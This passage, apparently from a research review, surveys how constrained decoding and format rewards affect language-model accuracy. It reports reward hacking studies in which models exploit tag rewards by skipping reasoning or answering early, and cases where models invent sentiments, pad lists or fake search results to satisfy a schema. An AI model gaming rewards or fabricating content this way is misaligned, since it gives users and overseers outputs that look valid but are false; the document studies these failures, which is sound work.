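On the arithmetic problems, 32.2% of the answers were right without a mask, but only 3.3% were both right and in a valid object. With the mask, 5.3% were both. The unmasked models may have written out working that the schema had no field for. In a smaller test with four models, a schema that included a short explanation raised the share of usable right answers from 26.8% to 36.5%, and reasoning before formatting raised it to 40.7%.

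Ray tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on a calendar task, in which it had to turn 200 meeting requests into objects with fields such as date, time and duration. All the objects were valid whether the format was only in the prompt or enforced with a mask, but the share that were correct fell from 91.5% with the prompt to 48.0% with the mask. Of the 104 incorrect objects under the mask, 102 had only the duration wrong, such as a 180-minute booking for a meeting requested as 30 minutes.

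Blocking invalid outputs can't have caused this 43.5-point loss, which looks like the best evidence that a mask can damage content, because the unmasked model produced no invalid outputs. Something else must have differed. The grammar may have been stricter than the validator, for example by fixing the order of the fields. The prompts may also have differed, because the printed template doesn't name the six required fields, yet every unmasked object contained them. An engine fault is also possible, since SmolLM2, another model in the study, scored differently on two serving programs with the same schema.

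A mask stricter than the real requirements can do harm. According to *Language Models Need Some Space*, programming-language masks that reject some valid programs can significantly impair a model's ability to write correct code.

The effect also varied between Ray's small models, so small size alone doesn't determine whether hard constraints lower accuracy. The constraints lowered accuracy for both Qwen models but raised it for SmolLM2-1.7B, which had done poorly when the prompt asked for JSON. A Qwen model with three billion parameters lost 15.3 points.

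### Habits learned in training

Training may also explain why models of similar size react so differently. *The Hidden Cost of Structure* (Schall and de Melo, 2025) tested 11 models, comparing base models, which have learned only to continue text, with instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests. Constrained decoding often helped the base models. It frequently made the instruction-tuned models worse at generating text, but their classification results stayed stable.

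Schall and de Melo analysed the probabilities that models gave to their outputs. They conclude that the mask pushes models away from natural language and towards structured text, to which they assign lower probability. If so, training a model on structured output could reduce the loss in reasoning quality, and the newer commercial models may be examples of this. A shortage of capacity does not obviously explain the loss, because instruction tuning doesn't make a model smaller.

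Fan also summarises two other papers that help show how general the problem is. One of them, Zhou (2026), studied constrained decoding in models that review and correct their own answers. It described "structure snowballing", in which a model puts following the format before reasoning. Self-correction should be sensitive to format constraints because the constrained text is itself the reasoning.

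Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used causal inference, a set of statistical methods for separating causes from coincidences, and found no causal effect of the output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. The differences that earlier studies attributed to the format may therefore have come from something else, such as the wording of the instructions. The small differences Fan found on GSM8K are consistent with this. But the format could still have a large effect in a few scenarios, so it matters whether those scenarios included hard problems and large schemas.

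### Experiments that would separate the explanations

No study has combined Fan's prose control with Lee and colleagues' comparison of masked and unmasked output. An experiment could do so by testing an open model under four conditions: a simple request to reason, a request for specific fields in prose, the same fields in JSON without a mask, and the same fields in JSON with a mask. A loss between the first and second conditions would come from the extra content, a loss between the second and third from the JSON notation, and a loss between the third and fourth from the mask.

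The token limit would have to be high enough that no output is cut off. The grammar would have to accept everything the validator accepts, including fields in a different order. The experimenters would need to mark every output both strictly and leniently, and repeat the free-form condition to measure how many answers change by chance.

Researchers could test the capacity account by keeping the answer format fixed and varying the difficulty of the problems. The account predicts that the loss grows as problems approach the model's limit, then shrinks when they are so hard that the model fails in any format. Fan found a hint of this shrinkage on 500 very hard problems, where Opus 4.7 solved 28.8% in free-form text and lost only 0.2 points in JSON. For a fair test, researchers would need to choose a measure of spare capacity before seeing the results.

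To find where an error begins, experimenters could copy a model's correct free-form reasoning into the reasoning field of a JSON object and let the model fill in the answer. If the model then answers correctly, the format must have made its reasoning worse. If it still answers incorrectly, the error occurs in the final step.

Researchers could use training to test whether the loss comes from habit or from limited capacity. If a model reasons much worse in structured output than in free-form text, and training on structured output removes that gap without improving its free-form reasoning, then it had enough capacity all along. Researchers can run this experiment on open models by comparing the same model before and after the training.

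## Do format rewards help or hinder learning to reason?

Training can teach a model to reason well inside a format only if the format reward doesn't damage the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training didn't show whether it does, but later experiments varied only the format reward. Most of them used mathematics problems with tags or a box around the final answer, not data schemas.

### A penalty that hit right answers

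In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models with GRPO on about 8,000 mathematics problems each. Their standard reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with nothing for format. For comparison, they tried a stricter reward that gave −1 to any response without its final answer in a box.

Under the stricter reward, Llama 3.1 8B soon wrote much longer responses without solving more problems, and its training collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B followed the format from the start, but later in training its accuracy fell and its reasoning became much shorter. Zeng and colleagues published these results only as curves. With the standard reward, average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 10.6% to 22.0% for Llama and from 40.3% to 55.2% for Qwen.

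Their explanation is that many base models can't yet follow the format, so the penalty punishes correct solutions. An invented group of four rollouts shows how:

| Rollout | Standard reward | Advantage | With the penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, no box | 1 | +1.73 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong, boxed | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | +1 |
| Wrong, boxed | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | +1 |
| Wrong, no box | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −1 |

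With the penalty, training makes the only right solution less probable and two wrong ones more probable.

A milder penalty avoids this reversal. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a reward that subtracts between 0 and 1 for a broken format, so a right answer in the wrong format still gets a positive reward. With a penalty of 0.5, the four rollouts above would get 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5, and the right solution would again have the highest advantage. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that simple additive format rewards often worked best and that more complicated rules could lower accuracy.

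Zeng and colleagues' experiment is therefore evidence against a harsh penalty, but not against every format reward. The collapse can also happen without a format reward, as it did when they trained Mistral 7B on problems that were too hard for it. Its responses again grew longer while its accuracy stayed the same. In both cases, the model rarely earned a reward for good reasoning.

### Learning the format from correctness alone

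In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models without a format reward. They used proximal policy optimization, an older reinforcement learning method than GRPO. The prompt asked for reasoning and an answer in separate tags, and the reward was 1 if the text between the answer tags matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The models usually followed this layout even before this training, and the share of responses that did so rose quickly during it. Hu and colleagues concluded that a format reward is unnecessary and might give the model something to exploit.

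However, their grader checked only the text between the answer tags, so a right answer anywhere else earned nothing. This is in effect a gated reward, and it gave the model an incentive to learn the tags. It was still milder than Zeng and colleagues' penalty, because a right answer in the wrong place scored the same as a wrong answer instead of lower.

The 32-billion-parameter model was trained for a tenth as many steps as a DeepSeek model built from the same base, but it scored higher on three benchmarks. The two projects also used different algorithms and data, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the format reward.

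*InftyThink+* (2026) makes a similar case for a model that reasons in rounds, writing a summary at the end of each round for the next one. If the model breaks the format, the software can't start the next round and the attempt fails. *InftyThink+* argues that the task reward therefore already enforces the format, and that an extra reward for format might encourage the model to match templates instead of reasoning better.

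*STVG-R1* (2026) compared training with and without a format reward for a model that locates objects in videos. The training curves were nearly identical, as expected, since the starting model already used the tags.

These results suggest that a format reward makes little difference if the model already follows the format most of the time. A model that rarely follows the format has more to gain from the reward, but a harsh penalty also hurts it most.

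### Training without an answer key

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, removed the correctness reward, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues did. They gave one point for a well-formed mathematical answer, right or wrong. For about the first 15 training steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved as fast with this reward as with a correctness reward. According to Xin and colleagues, about 85% of the total improvement came in those steps. After that, the model trained on format alone barely improved.

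They then added a reward for length. If x is the response's length as a share of the maximum, the length reward is

1 − (1 − 2x)² for x ≤ ½

1 − 2 × (2x − 1)² for x > ½

The length reward peaks at 1 when the response uses half the available length and falls to −1 at the limit. A malformed response can't earn more than zero in total. Xin and colleagues also tried a reward from earlier work that keeps rising with length. With that reward, 52.9% of responses had reached the limit by step 54.

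The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on MATH-500 and two American competitions, the 2024 AIME and the 2023 AMC.

| Model | Untrained | Correctness reward | Format only | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (OctoThinker) | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 |
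| Mistral 7B (Mathstral) | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.7 |

The format reward alone produced 91% of the correctness reward's improvement for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 59% for the Llama model and 44% for the Mistral model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 3.8 points higher when trained with the format and length reward than with the correctness reward, but this lead is weak evidence because part of it comes from solving two more of the 30 AIME problems.

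A reward that never checks answers can't teach a model new mathematics. Xin and colleagues think it activates abilities the model already has. To test this, they ran each version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B 64 times on every MATH-500 problem. The model solved 94.0% of the problems at least once before this training, 94.0% after training on format alone, and 94.4% after training on correctness.

Zeng and colleagues got a different result with Mistral-Small-24B, which they trained on correctness. On two competitions, the trained model stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of its base model when both had the same number of attempts, up to 128. Both findings can be true, because a model that already solves 94% of the problems in 64 attempts has almost no room to improve on that measure. Xin and colleagues also expect their method to do little for a weak base model.

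### Better reasoning or more readable answers

Some of these gains come from answers that the grader could not read before training. In a separate test on MATH-500, Xin and colleagues reported how many answers were right and how many were well-formed. The last column divides the first number by the second, which gives the share of well-formed answers that were right, assuming that the grader accepted only well-formed answers.

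| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Right (%) | Well-formed (%) | Right among well-formed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.7 | 87.3 | 70.7 |
| Trained on format only | 70.1 | 96.3 | 72.8 |
| Trained on correctness | 74.0 | 95.0 | 77.9 |

If the figure in the last column had stayed at 70.7%, the increase in well-formed answers alone would have lifted accuracy to 68.1% with the format reward and 67.1% with the correctness reward. On this estimate, that increase accounts for about three quarters of the format reward's gain and a little under half of the correctness reward's. The rest of the correctness reward's gain came from better answers.

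The size of the gain also depends on how researchers measure the untrained model. That same model scored 61.7% when Xin and colleagues sampled its responses, but only 50.8% with greedy decoding. Training on format alone added 8 points in the first test and 22 in the second. Baseline scores can differ even more between research groups. Xin and colleagues measured 1.0% on MATH-500 for the untrained DeepSeek-Math-7B, while Zeng and colleagues measured 19.4%. Most of the 26 points that the format reward added to Xin and colleagues' figure may only have made up for a prompt or grader that didn't suit the model.

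Later work supports this suspicion:

- *R³L* (2026) compares two answer formats without any training. On GSM8K, two Qwen2.5 models scored about 7 points lower with thinking and answer tags than with the boxed answers they had learned to give. Llama 3.2 3B scored nearly the same in both formats. Training a Qwen2.5 model with tags could thus raise its score simply by getting it used to them.
- *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) summarises a study that followed a model through reinforcement learning. Its accuracy rose far more when the grader accepted only the trained format than when it also accepted other formats. The same paper reports that a team at Xiaomi saw its model spend the first training steps mainly adapting to the program that extracts answers.
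- *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, describes a model that seemed broken after training. It had used up its 512 tokens before reaching the boxed answer, so the grader picked an intermediate number instead. With a longer limit and a stricter grader, the trained model scored 90.5% and its base model 89.5%, a difference that the paper attributes to noise.

Researchers can reduce the problem by grading the base model more leniently. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) found that a base model often did not follow the expected answer format, so the study used clearer prompts and a grader that recognised several other formats.

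Even then, a higher score needn't mean that the model's internal reasoning has changed. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training with automatically checked rewards changes which outputs a model produces, but not how it internally represents errors in arithmetic reasoning. That finding doesn't show whether the answers are better chosen or just tidier.

### When no rollout is right

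Developers often reward correct formatting much less than a correct answer, so that the model can't do well on format alone. With GRPO, this precaution fails on the hardest problems.

Suppose the shop pays 1 point for the right sentiment and 0.1 for a valid object. A customer writes a sarcastic ticket, and all four rollouts choose the wrong sentiment. Two of them are valid, so the rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.05, and the advantages are

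(0.1 − 0.05) ÷ 0.05 = +1 for the valid objects

(0 − 0.05) ÷ 0.05 = −1 for the invalid ones

Rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, which gives the same advantages. The small format reward therefore determines the whole update and has the same effect as a reward ten times its size. Without the format reward, the group would have produced no update.

The update moves the model toward the valid objects the shop wants, but it also reinforces the wrong sentiment in the two valid objects and whatever reasoning led to it. Once all four objects are valid but still wrong, the model learns nothing more from that ticket. *What Broke & Why* describes this result as a common complaint in online forums, with the format reward at its maximum and accuracy at exactly zero.

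Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, derive the same danger without GRPO's normalisation. They consider a reward of α for a right answer, β for a wrong answer in the right format and γ for anything else. For a given problem, the update to the model's reasoning has two parts:

- a pull towards reasoning that leads to right answers, with strength (α − β) × P(right)
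- a pull towards reasoning that leads to well-formed answers, with strength (β − γ) × P(well-formed)

The shop's rewards correspond to α = 1.1, β = 0.1 and γ = 0. If the model gets a ticket right 60% of the time and writes a valid object 90% of the time, the pull towards correctness has a strength of 0.6 and the pull towards format has a strength of 0.09. If it gets the ticket right only 1% of the time, the pull towards correctness falls to 0.01, and the pull towards format, still 0.09, is nine times as strong. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a model will tend to exploit the format reward on problems that are hard to solve but easy to format.

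Making the reward for a wrong answer negative doesn't help, because only the differences between rewards matter. Rewards of 1, 0 and −0.1 produce the same update as 1.1, 0.1 and 0. Zhou and colleagues instead suggest dividing each part of the reward by the model's measured success rate on that part. The strengths of the correctness and format rewards then stay at 1 and 0.1, however hard the problem is. If no rollout is correct, though, there is no correctness reward to scale up, and the format reward is again the only one left.

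### Normalising each reward separately

Liu and colleagues' separate normalisation, GDPO, doesn't stop the format reward from determining the whole update when no rollout is right. On the sarcastic ticket, all four correctness scores are zero, so with a small constant in the denominator their advantages are zero too. The format advantages are still +1, +1, −1 and −1.

It can even strengthen the format reward on easier tickets. The table shows a group with one right answer, with the small constant left out of the calculations. In the last column, the developer gives a full point for format, normalises it, then multiplies the result by 0.1.

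| Rollout | Correctness + format | GRPO | Separate normalisation | Separate, weighted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, valid | 1 + 0.1 | +1.73 | +2.73 | +1.83 |
| Wrong, valid | 0 + 0.1 | −0.43 | +0.42 | −0.48 |
| Wrong, invalid | 0 + 0 | −0.65 | −1.58 | −0.68 |
| Wrong, invalid | 0 + 0 | −0.65 | −1.58 | −0.68 |

Normalising a reward of 0.1 removes the effect of its small size, so the wrong but valid object now gets a positive advantage. Applying the weight after normalising prevents this and also shrinks the advantages on the sarcastic ticket to +0.1 and −0.1. GDPO's final step normalises the summed advantages across the whole training batch, so the sarcastic ticket's advantages stay small relative to those of other tickets.

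Separate normalisation does solve another problem, which arises when two rewards conflict. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* points out that this can happen when, for instance, the right answers tend to be badly formatted. The total reward is then nearly the same for every response, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation of these totals, which is close to zero, so trivial differences become large advantages. Separate normalisation avoids this because the denominator no longer depends on the totals.

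GDPO also doesn't make the format compulsory. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which proposes a competing method for training caregiver agents, notes that under GDPO a high score on the task can outweigh a safety violation. The reward for a correct answer could likewise outweigh the format reward lost by producing an invalid object. A developer who wants to rule that out needs a gated reward, but then right answers in the wrong format risk receiving no reward.

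### How models exploit tag rewards

A reward for tags does not check the text between them. In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, Tarek and Beheshti (2025) studied two ways models exploit this on multiple-choice medical questions, both of which an earlier project, Med-RLVR, had reported.

In the first, the model gives its answer immediately. For example, when a model was asked how to treat a man with itchy, watery eyes, it wrote only that ketotifen eye drops were the most appropriate treatment in its thinking block, and then gave the matching letter. It used the tags correctly but wrote no reasoning. In the second, the model works through the options in ordinary prose before it opens the thinking block, so the reasoning is in the wrong place.

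Tarek and Beheshti subtract a penalty for each behaviour:

reward = answer score − 0.5 × early-answer penalty − 0.3 × structure penalty

The answer score is 1 for a right answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The published formula omits right answers in the wrong format, the case that caused trouble for Zeng and colleagues. A small language model detects early answers by measuring how close in meaning the thinking block is to phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the similarity score passes a threshold, that score becomes the penalty. The structure penalty is a fixed amount, applied when there are too many words before the thinking block.

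The experiment used two models with three billion parameters each, trained on 1,000 questions and tested on 200 questions from the same collection and 200 from another. The table compares fine-tuned models with and without the composite reward. A response counts as a violation if it gives the answer early or has too much text before the thinking block.

| Model and questions | Violations without | Violations with | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
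|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, same collection | 23% | 5% | 34% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5, other collection | 45% | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| Llama 3.2, same collection | 11% | 6% | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 3.2, other collection | 32% | 36% | 20% | 15% |

The penalties worked well for Qwen2.5, but on unfamiliar questions Llama 3.2 broke the rules slightly more often and gave fewer right answers. The untrained Llama model had the lowest violation rate on the original collection, at 3%. The test also used the same kind of detector as the training reward, so a model that learned to reveal its answer in different wording would appear to have improved. Fifteen people preferred the penalised Llama model's responses to the untrained model's more than five times as often as the reverse. The comparison left out the model that had only been fine-tuned, so it can't show that the penalties caused this preference.

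Removing format checks can also lead a model to skip its reasoning. In *Think Twice* (2025), a model trained without these checks to judge other models' answers learned to give only its verdict. A pass/fail reward within a required format worked best.

A loose format can also fail to stop a model from rambling. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes training a trillion-parameter model, the first format reward required only a thinking block, and the model added endless garbled text after its answer. The paper calls this exploitation, but the reward didn't rise, so the format seems to have failed to discourage the garbled text rather than encouraged it. The developers then also required answer tags and gave credit only if the response ended right after the closing tag. *PrAg-PO* reports a less successful attempt to solve the same problem, in which a rule that allowed fewer than 70 characters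 after the boxed answer could make training collapse early.

Preventing some of these faults doesn't require a reward. In one of Tarek and Beheshti's tests, 13% of the responses from a model trained without the penalties broke the rules, nearly all by putting too much text before the thinking block. A mask that made every response start with the opening tag would have prevented those violations without any training, but it could not have made the model reason inside the block.

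## What happens when the schema leaves no room for the right answer

The mathematics problems in these training experiments had right answers, and a box or a pair of tags could hold them. A data schema doesn't always have room for the right answer. The shop's schema requires a sentiment, at least one complaint and a quotation from every ticket, including tickets that contain none of these. There are four ways in which the schema and the right output can conflict:

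- The information is missing. A customer phones the shop and nobody transcribes the call, so the ticket contains no words to quote.
- The right answer is "none of these". A customer has mixed feelings, or has nothing to complain about.
- The schema forbids a necessary step. The model has to look up an order before it can answer, but the grammar allows only the finished object.
- The model should refuse. A message asks for something that the developer has trained the model not to provide.

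In all four cases, the schema excludes the right answer, so Nguyen and colleagues' proof that masking does no harm doesn't apply. A mask sets the right answer's probability to zero, so the software receives a valid but wrong output.

### Forms that ask for missing information

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave 13 models questions that had no answer and varied only the output format. One set of inputs, which closely resembles the running example, pairs 20 support tickets whose message reads "call audio not transcribed" with a schema that requires the customer's sentiment, the main complaints and a representative quotation. The other set has 40 social-media posts that show the number of likes and replies but not the text of the replies, and the model has to describe how people reacted.

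Usman compared three formats:

1. The model answers in a few sentences of prose.
2. The model fills in a schema in which every field has an escape value, an allowed value that means "unknown", "none of these" or "insufficient evidence".
3. The model fills in a schema with required fields and no escape values.

The inputs contain no evidence, so any concrete value is invented. A program can therefore score the JSON outputs. A language model judged the prose outputs. The table shows how often, in per cent, eight of the models invented a reaction to the posts.

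| Model | Prose | Schema with escape values | Required fields, no escape values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 1 of 40 prose answers and in all 40 objects with required fields. In one case, it described opinion as "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had not been given. Haiku and Opus have low scores in the last column because they broke the schema. Haiku's 40 replies were all prose explanations of why it couldn't fill in the fields honestly, and Opus broke the schema in 39 of 53 trials. Software that expects an object would treat these replies as failures.

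The 100% figures need careful reading because a valid object must name a sentiment, and none of the listed sentiments is correct. Any model that follows the schema therefore invents an answer, so the last column mainly measures whether a model will break the schema.

The individual fields on the support tickets are more informative. GPT-5.5 chose a sentiment for all 20 untranscribed calls, calling one customer "frustrated" because the ticket was high priority and listed three earlier contacts. But it invented complaints in only three cases and never invented a quotation, writing in the quotation field that none was available. Without an escape value, a model can still give an honest answer in a free text field but not in a fixed list.

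The Claude models invented nothing on the tickets. Haiku and Sonnet declined in prose every time, and Opus returned a JSON object of its own design, with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. But Sonnet had invented a crowd's reactions in 90% of trials, so a model's behaviour on one kind of input doesn't reliably predict its behaviour on another. When the tickets included a transcript, all four commercial models filled in every field correctly, so the Claude models weren't declining out of general caution.

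Instructions in the prompt only partly prevented invented answers. In an earlier version of the task, telling models not to infer sentiment cut the rate of invention in prose from 39% to 4%. With required fields, the same instruction made no difference for four of the six models tested, though Phi-4 began to return null in every field and its invention rate fell from 100% to zero. This test had only ten trials per model.

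Usman concludes that the form itself causes models to invent reactions. GPT-5.5's results strongly support this, but those of most of the open models do not. Seven of the nine invented a reaction in at least 88% of their prose answers, so the schema could not raise the rate much.

The study is also limited by having a single author and small sets of English inputs generated from templates. With 40 trials, a measured rate of 100% is compatible with a true rate of about 91%. The commercial models received the schema only in the prompt, through command-line programs that may add their own instructions, so the GPT-5.5 result doesn't show what OpenAI's schema-enforcing service would return.

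Two-pass generation wouldn't solve this problem by itself. GPT-5.5 would probably write an honest draft, but the second call would still have to put a sentiment in the object.

### Escape values that models leave unused

Usman also tested five open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, under constrained decoding. The grammar allowed "insufficient_evidence" as a sentiment and null for the list of themes and the quoted reaction. None of the models ever used an escape value in any of these three fields. They used one 12 times in a fourth field, for the level of controversy, after they had already invented the rest. (The text of the paper gives 203 trials, but its table shows 40 for each of the five models, which makes 200.)

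According to Usman, the models could produce the escape value but avoided it when using it meant giving no answer. A simpler possible explanation is that they usually failed to detect that the evidence was missing. The same five models invented a reaction in 82% to 100% of their prose answers.

Even a model that detects the problem may not use an escape value under a mask. Suppose that, without a mask, a model explains in prose that there is no transcript 90% of the time and writes an object the other 10%. In those objects it chooses "negative" three times as often as "insufficient_evidence", so 92.5% of all its outputs are honest about the sentiment. A mask blocks the prose, and if the odds between the two labels stay the same, only 25% of outputs are honest. The probability of the prose explanation doesn't pass to the escape value, because the decoder doesn't compare their meanings.

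Some developers specify a filler in advance. In *SO-Bench*, Feng and colleagues prompted models to fill missing required fields with the schema's default. If there was no default, models were to use the first value on the list for a field with fixed options, and hash signs for a text field. Under these rules, the shop's object for an untranscribed call would have the sentiment "positive" and the quotation "#". The shop's software could recognise the hash sign as a filler, but it couldn't distinguish this "positive" from a real one.

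### Lists with a minimum length

Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, tested minimum lengths like the one on the shop's list of complaints. They used eight open models with 0.8 to 32 billion parameters and 558 real documents, such as e-mails, receipts and job advertisements. They published their plan before the main experiment. The model had to list all items of one kind, such as all requests in an e-mail, and the schema required at least one, three or five items.

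The middle column below covers documents for which the schema required at least three or five items and the document had fewer true ones. The last column covers 105 documents that, like the thank-you note, had no true items when the schema required at least one. The figures are percentages.

| Condition | List longer than the true one | At least one entry when there should be none |
|---|---|---|
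| No minimum | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Minimum in the prompt only | 55.4 | 42.3 |
| Same, with a line saying that fewer items are fine | 31.0 | 31.8 |
| Minimum enforced by a mask | 90.1 | 82.4 |
| Same, with "N/A" allowed | 51.0 | 30.0 |

The mask nearly always led the model to write a false entry when the document had too few true ones. The mask necessarily affects the list's length, but the model could still have filled the gaps with a placeholder such as "none found", which Barali and Paudel did not count as an entry.

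Allowing "N/A" helped much more here than escape values did in Usman's test of masked models. The prompt also told the models when to use "N/A", and most of the documents contained some true items, which may have made it easier to tell when the list was complete. The two smallest models still padded more than 80% of their lists, so in both studies the escape value did little to help very small models.

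Most of the false entries were real text from the document. From an e-mail with one request, Qwen3.5-9B produced three entries: the request, a sentence that contained no request, and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan". When the prompt set a minimum number of entries, nearly half of the extra entries passed a check that their text occurs in the source. The shop could run the same check on its quotations, but the check would miss this kind of error.

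Validating the output and retrying can make the answers worse. When a model returned a list that was too short, Barali and Paudel sent it the validation error and asked again. Of the lists that Qwen3.5-9B had to redo, 10% had too many entries before the retry and 69% afterwards. For Kimi K3, the share rose from 14% to 78%. Padding was also more common when the model reasoned before answering. When the prompt set a minimum length, Qwen3.5-9B padded 81–83% of its lists with thinking turned on, compared with 43–47% without it. A search for key phrases suggests that the reasoning mentioned the shortage in nearly nine out of ten padded cases.

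The line saying that fewer items are fine raised the share of true items that the models missed from 17.0% to 24.3%. The simplest remedy is to leave out the minimum. High minimums are rare in practice, but 7.7% of the real schemas in JSONSchemaBench require at least one entry in some list of strings or objects. Barali and Paudel tested no closed models, so the rates they found may not hold for commercial services.

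### A router with no suitable tool

An agent often uses a small model as a router, which chooses a tool for each request. If no tool fits, the right answer is to call none. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested whether a mask makes a router worse at this, even when the mask allows the answer "None". (This is a different Lee from the first author of *The Format Tax*, which excluded function calling from its conclusions.)

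Lee took 200 queries from a public benchmark and used each one twice, once with the right tool among ten candidates and once with ten unsuitable tools. The prompt told the model to answer "None" if nothing fitted. It was the same in all three conditions:

1. Free: the model could write up to 256 tokens.
2. One line: the decoder stopped the output at the first line break.
3. Mask: the model had one line, and the decoder allowed only the ten names and "None".

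The middle condition is necessary because a grammar also determines where the output ends. Without that condition, any harm from cutting off the answer would look like harm from blocking tokens. The table gives percentage accuracy for three Qwen3 models on English and Korean queries.

| Model and language | "None" right: free | One line | Mask | Tool right: free | One line | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
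| 0.6B, English | 65.0 | 59.0 | 35.5 | 26.0 | 16.5 | 43.0 |
| 0.6B, Korean | 64.0 | 44.0 | 63.5 | 18.5 | 6.0 | 38.5 |
| 1.7B, English | 77.0 | 74.5 | 50.5 | 33.8 | 34.0 | 45.0 |
| 1.7B, Korean | 73.0 | 61.5 | 48.5 | 30.9 | 30.5 | 41.0 |
| 4B, English | 57.0 | 57.0 | 48.2 | 12.9 | 66.6 | 72.5 |
| 4B, Korean | 58.2 | 57.7 | 59.7 | 6.0 | 55.2 | 68.7 |

Compared with free generation, the mask lowered accuracy on the "None" cases in four of the six rows, by up to 29.5 points. In the other two rows the change was too small to distinguish from zero. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping at the first line (the middle condition) lowered accuracy by 20.0 points, and the mask then raised it by 19.5. Without the middle condition, only the net loss of half a point would have been visible.

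The mask improved tool choice in every row, by 10 to 63 points over free generation. Most of the gain for the 4-billion-parameter model came from the one-line limit. Lee's scoring counts an answer that names two tools as wrong, and a long explanation probably names several.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often no tool fits. For the smallest model in English, the mask adds 17.0 points when a tool is needed and removes 29.5 when none is. If s is the share of requests that need no tool, overall accuracy rises when

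(1 − s) × 17.0 > s × 29.5

which means s must be below about 37%. This treats both kinds of error as equally costly. A router that sends a legal question to a weather service may do more harm than one that fails to call a tool.

Lee argues that the mask repairs unreadable output and doesn't improve the model's judgment. Compared with the one-line condition, the mask corrected 698 wrong answers to the "None" cases, and 545 of these had contained no readable answer. The scoring rule had not rejected a correct decision in any of the 698. The remaining 153 had been readable but wrong, so the mask did improve some decisions.

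Feasible mass, a measure from Reddy and colleagues, partly predicted the harm. In an analysis Lee added after seeing the results, the amount of probability the mask blocked at the first token was unrelated to the harm when it was below about 0.48, but strongly related above that.

The models were small, belonged to one family and ran on one grammar engine. Lee also gave them the prompts as plain text to continue, without the chat format they were trained on. With the chat format, the same models produced far fewer unreadable answers, so both the losses and the repairs might differ in an ordinary application.

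### A mask that blocks tool calls

Lee's mask covered the choice of tool, but a mask meant for the final answer can prevent tool use altogether. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) reports this problem in a commercial agent that researches companies. The agent's tasks, such as checking whether a buyer is legitimate, require at least one search. Li and colleagues tested each model with tools only, with a JSON schema only, and with both.

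All six open models, which had 20 to 397 billion parameters, called a tool in every session when they had tools but no schema. None of them called a tool when the schema was also active. The one closed model, GPT-5.4-mini, called tools every time in both conditions. Each model had only five rounds per condition, but a change from every session to none is hard to attribute to chance.

The models still returned objects. GPT-OSS-20B tended to return empty lists, and Qwen3.5-122B filled a field with "Simulated Web Search Results". Other models noted in the object that a search was necessary. Only the empty lists and the notes would alert someone reading the output.

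Li and colleagues traced the cause in one serving program, SGLang. The Qwen models call a tool by writing a special tag that begins with an angle bracket. A JSON object must begin with a curly bracket, so the mask blocks the tag at the start of the output. JSON allows an angle bracket inside a string, but a tag written there would only be part of a field's text. Li and colleagues did not trace the other models' tool-call formats in the same way, so the explanation is less certain for those models.

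Setting the service to require a tool call made no difference, and neither did further training, including GRPO on 200 examples and fine-tuning on 6,000. Training can make a tool call more probable, but the mask then sets that probability to zero. Forced function calling has the opposite fault, because the model can write only the call.

Two-pass generation solved the problem. In the first pass, the model could use tools and had no schema. In the second, it had the schema and the search results but no tools. Every session then included tool calls, usually five to eight, and ended in a valid object, but two-pass generation required an extra model call.

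A grammar that accepts either a tool call or the final object should also work, since the mask would then block neither. Anthropic's documentation describes combining JSON outputs with enforced schemas for tool inputs, so that Claude can call tools and still return a structured final answer.

### Refusals and unfinished outputs in commercial services

Commercial services let a model depart from the schema when it refuses for safety reasons. According to OpenAI's guide, software can detect these refusals. OpenAI puts them in a separate field because a refusal doesn't necessarily fit the developer's schema, according to an earlier copy of the guide.

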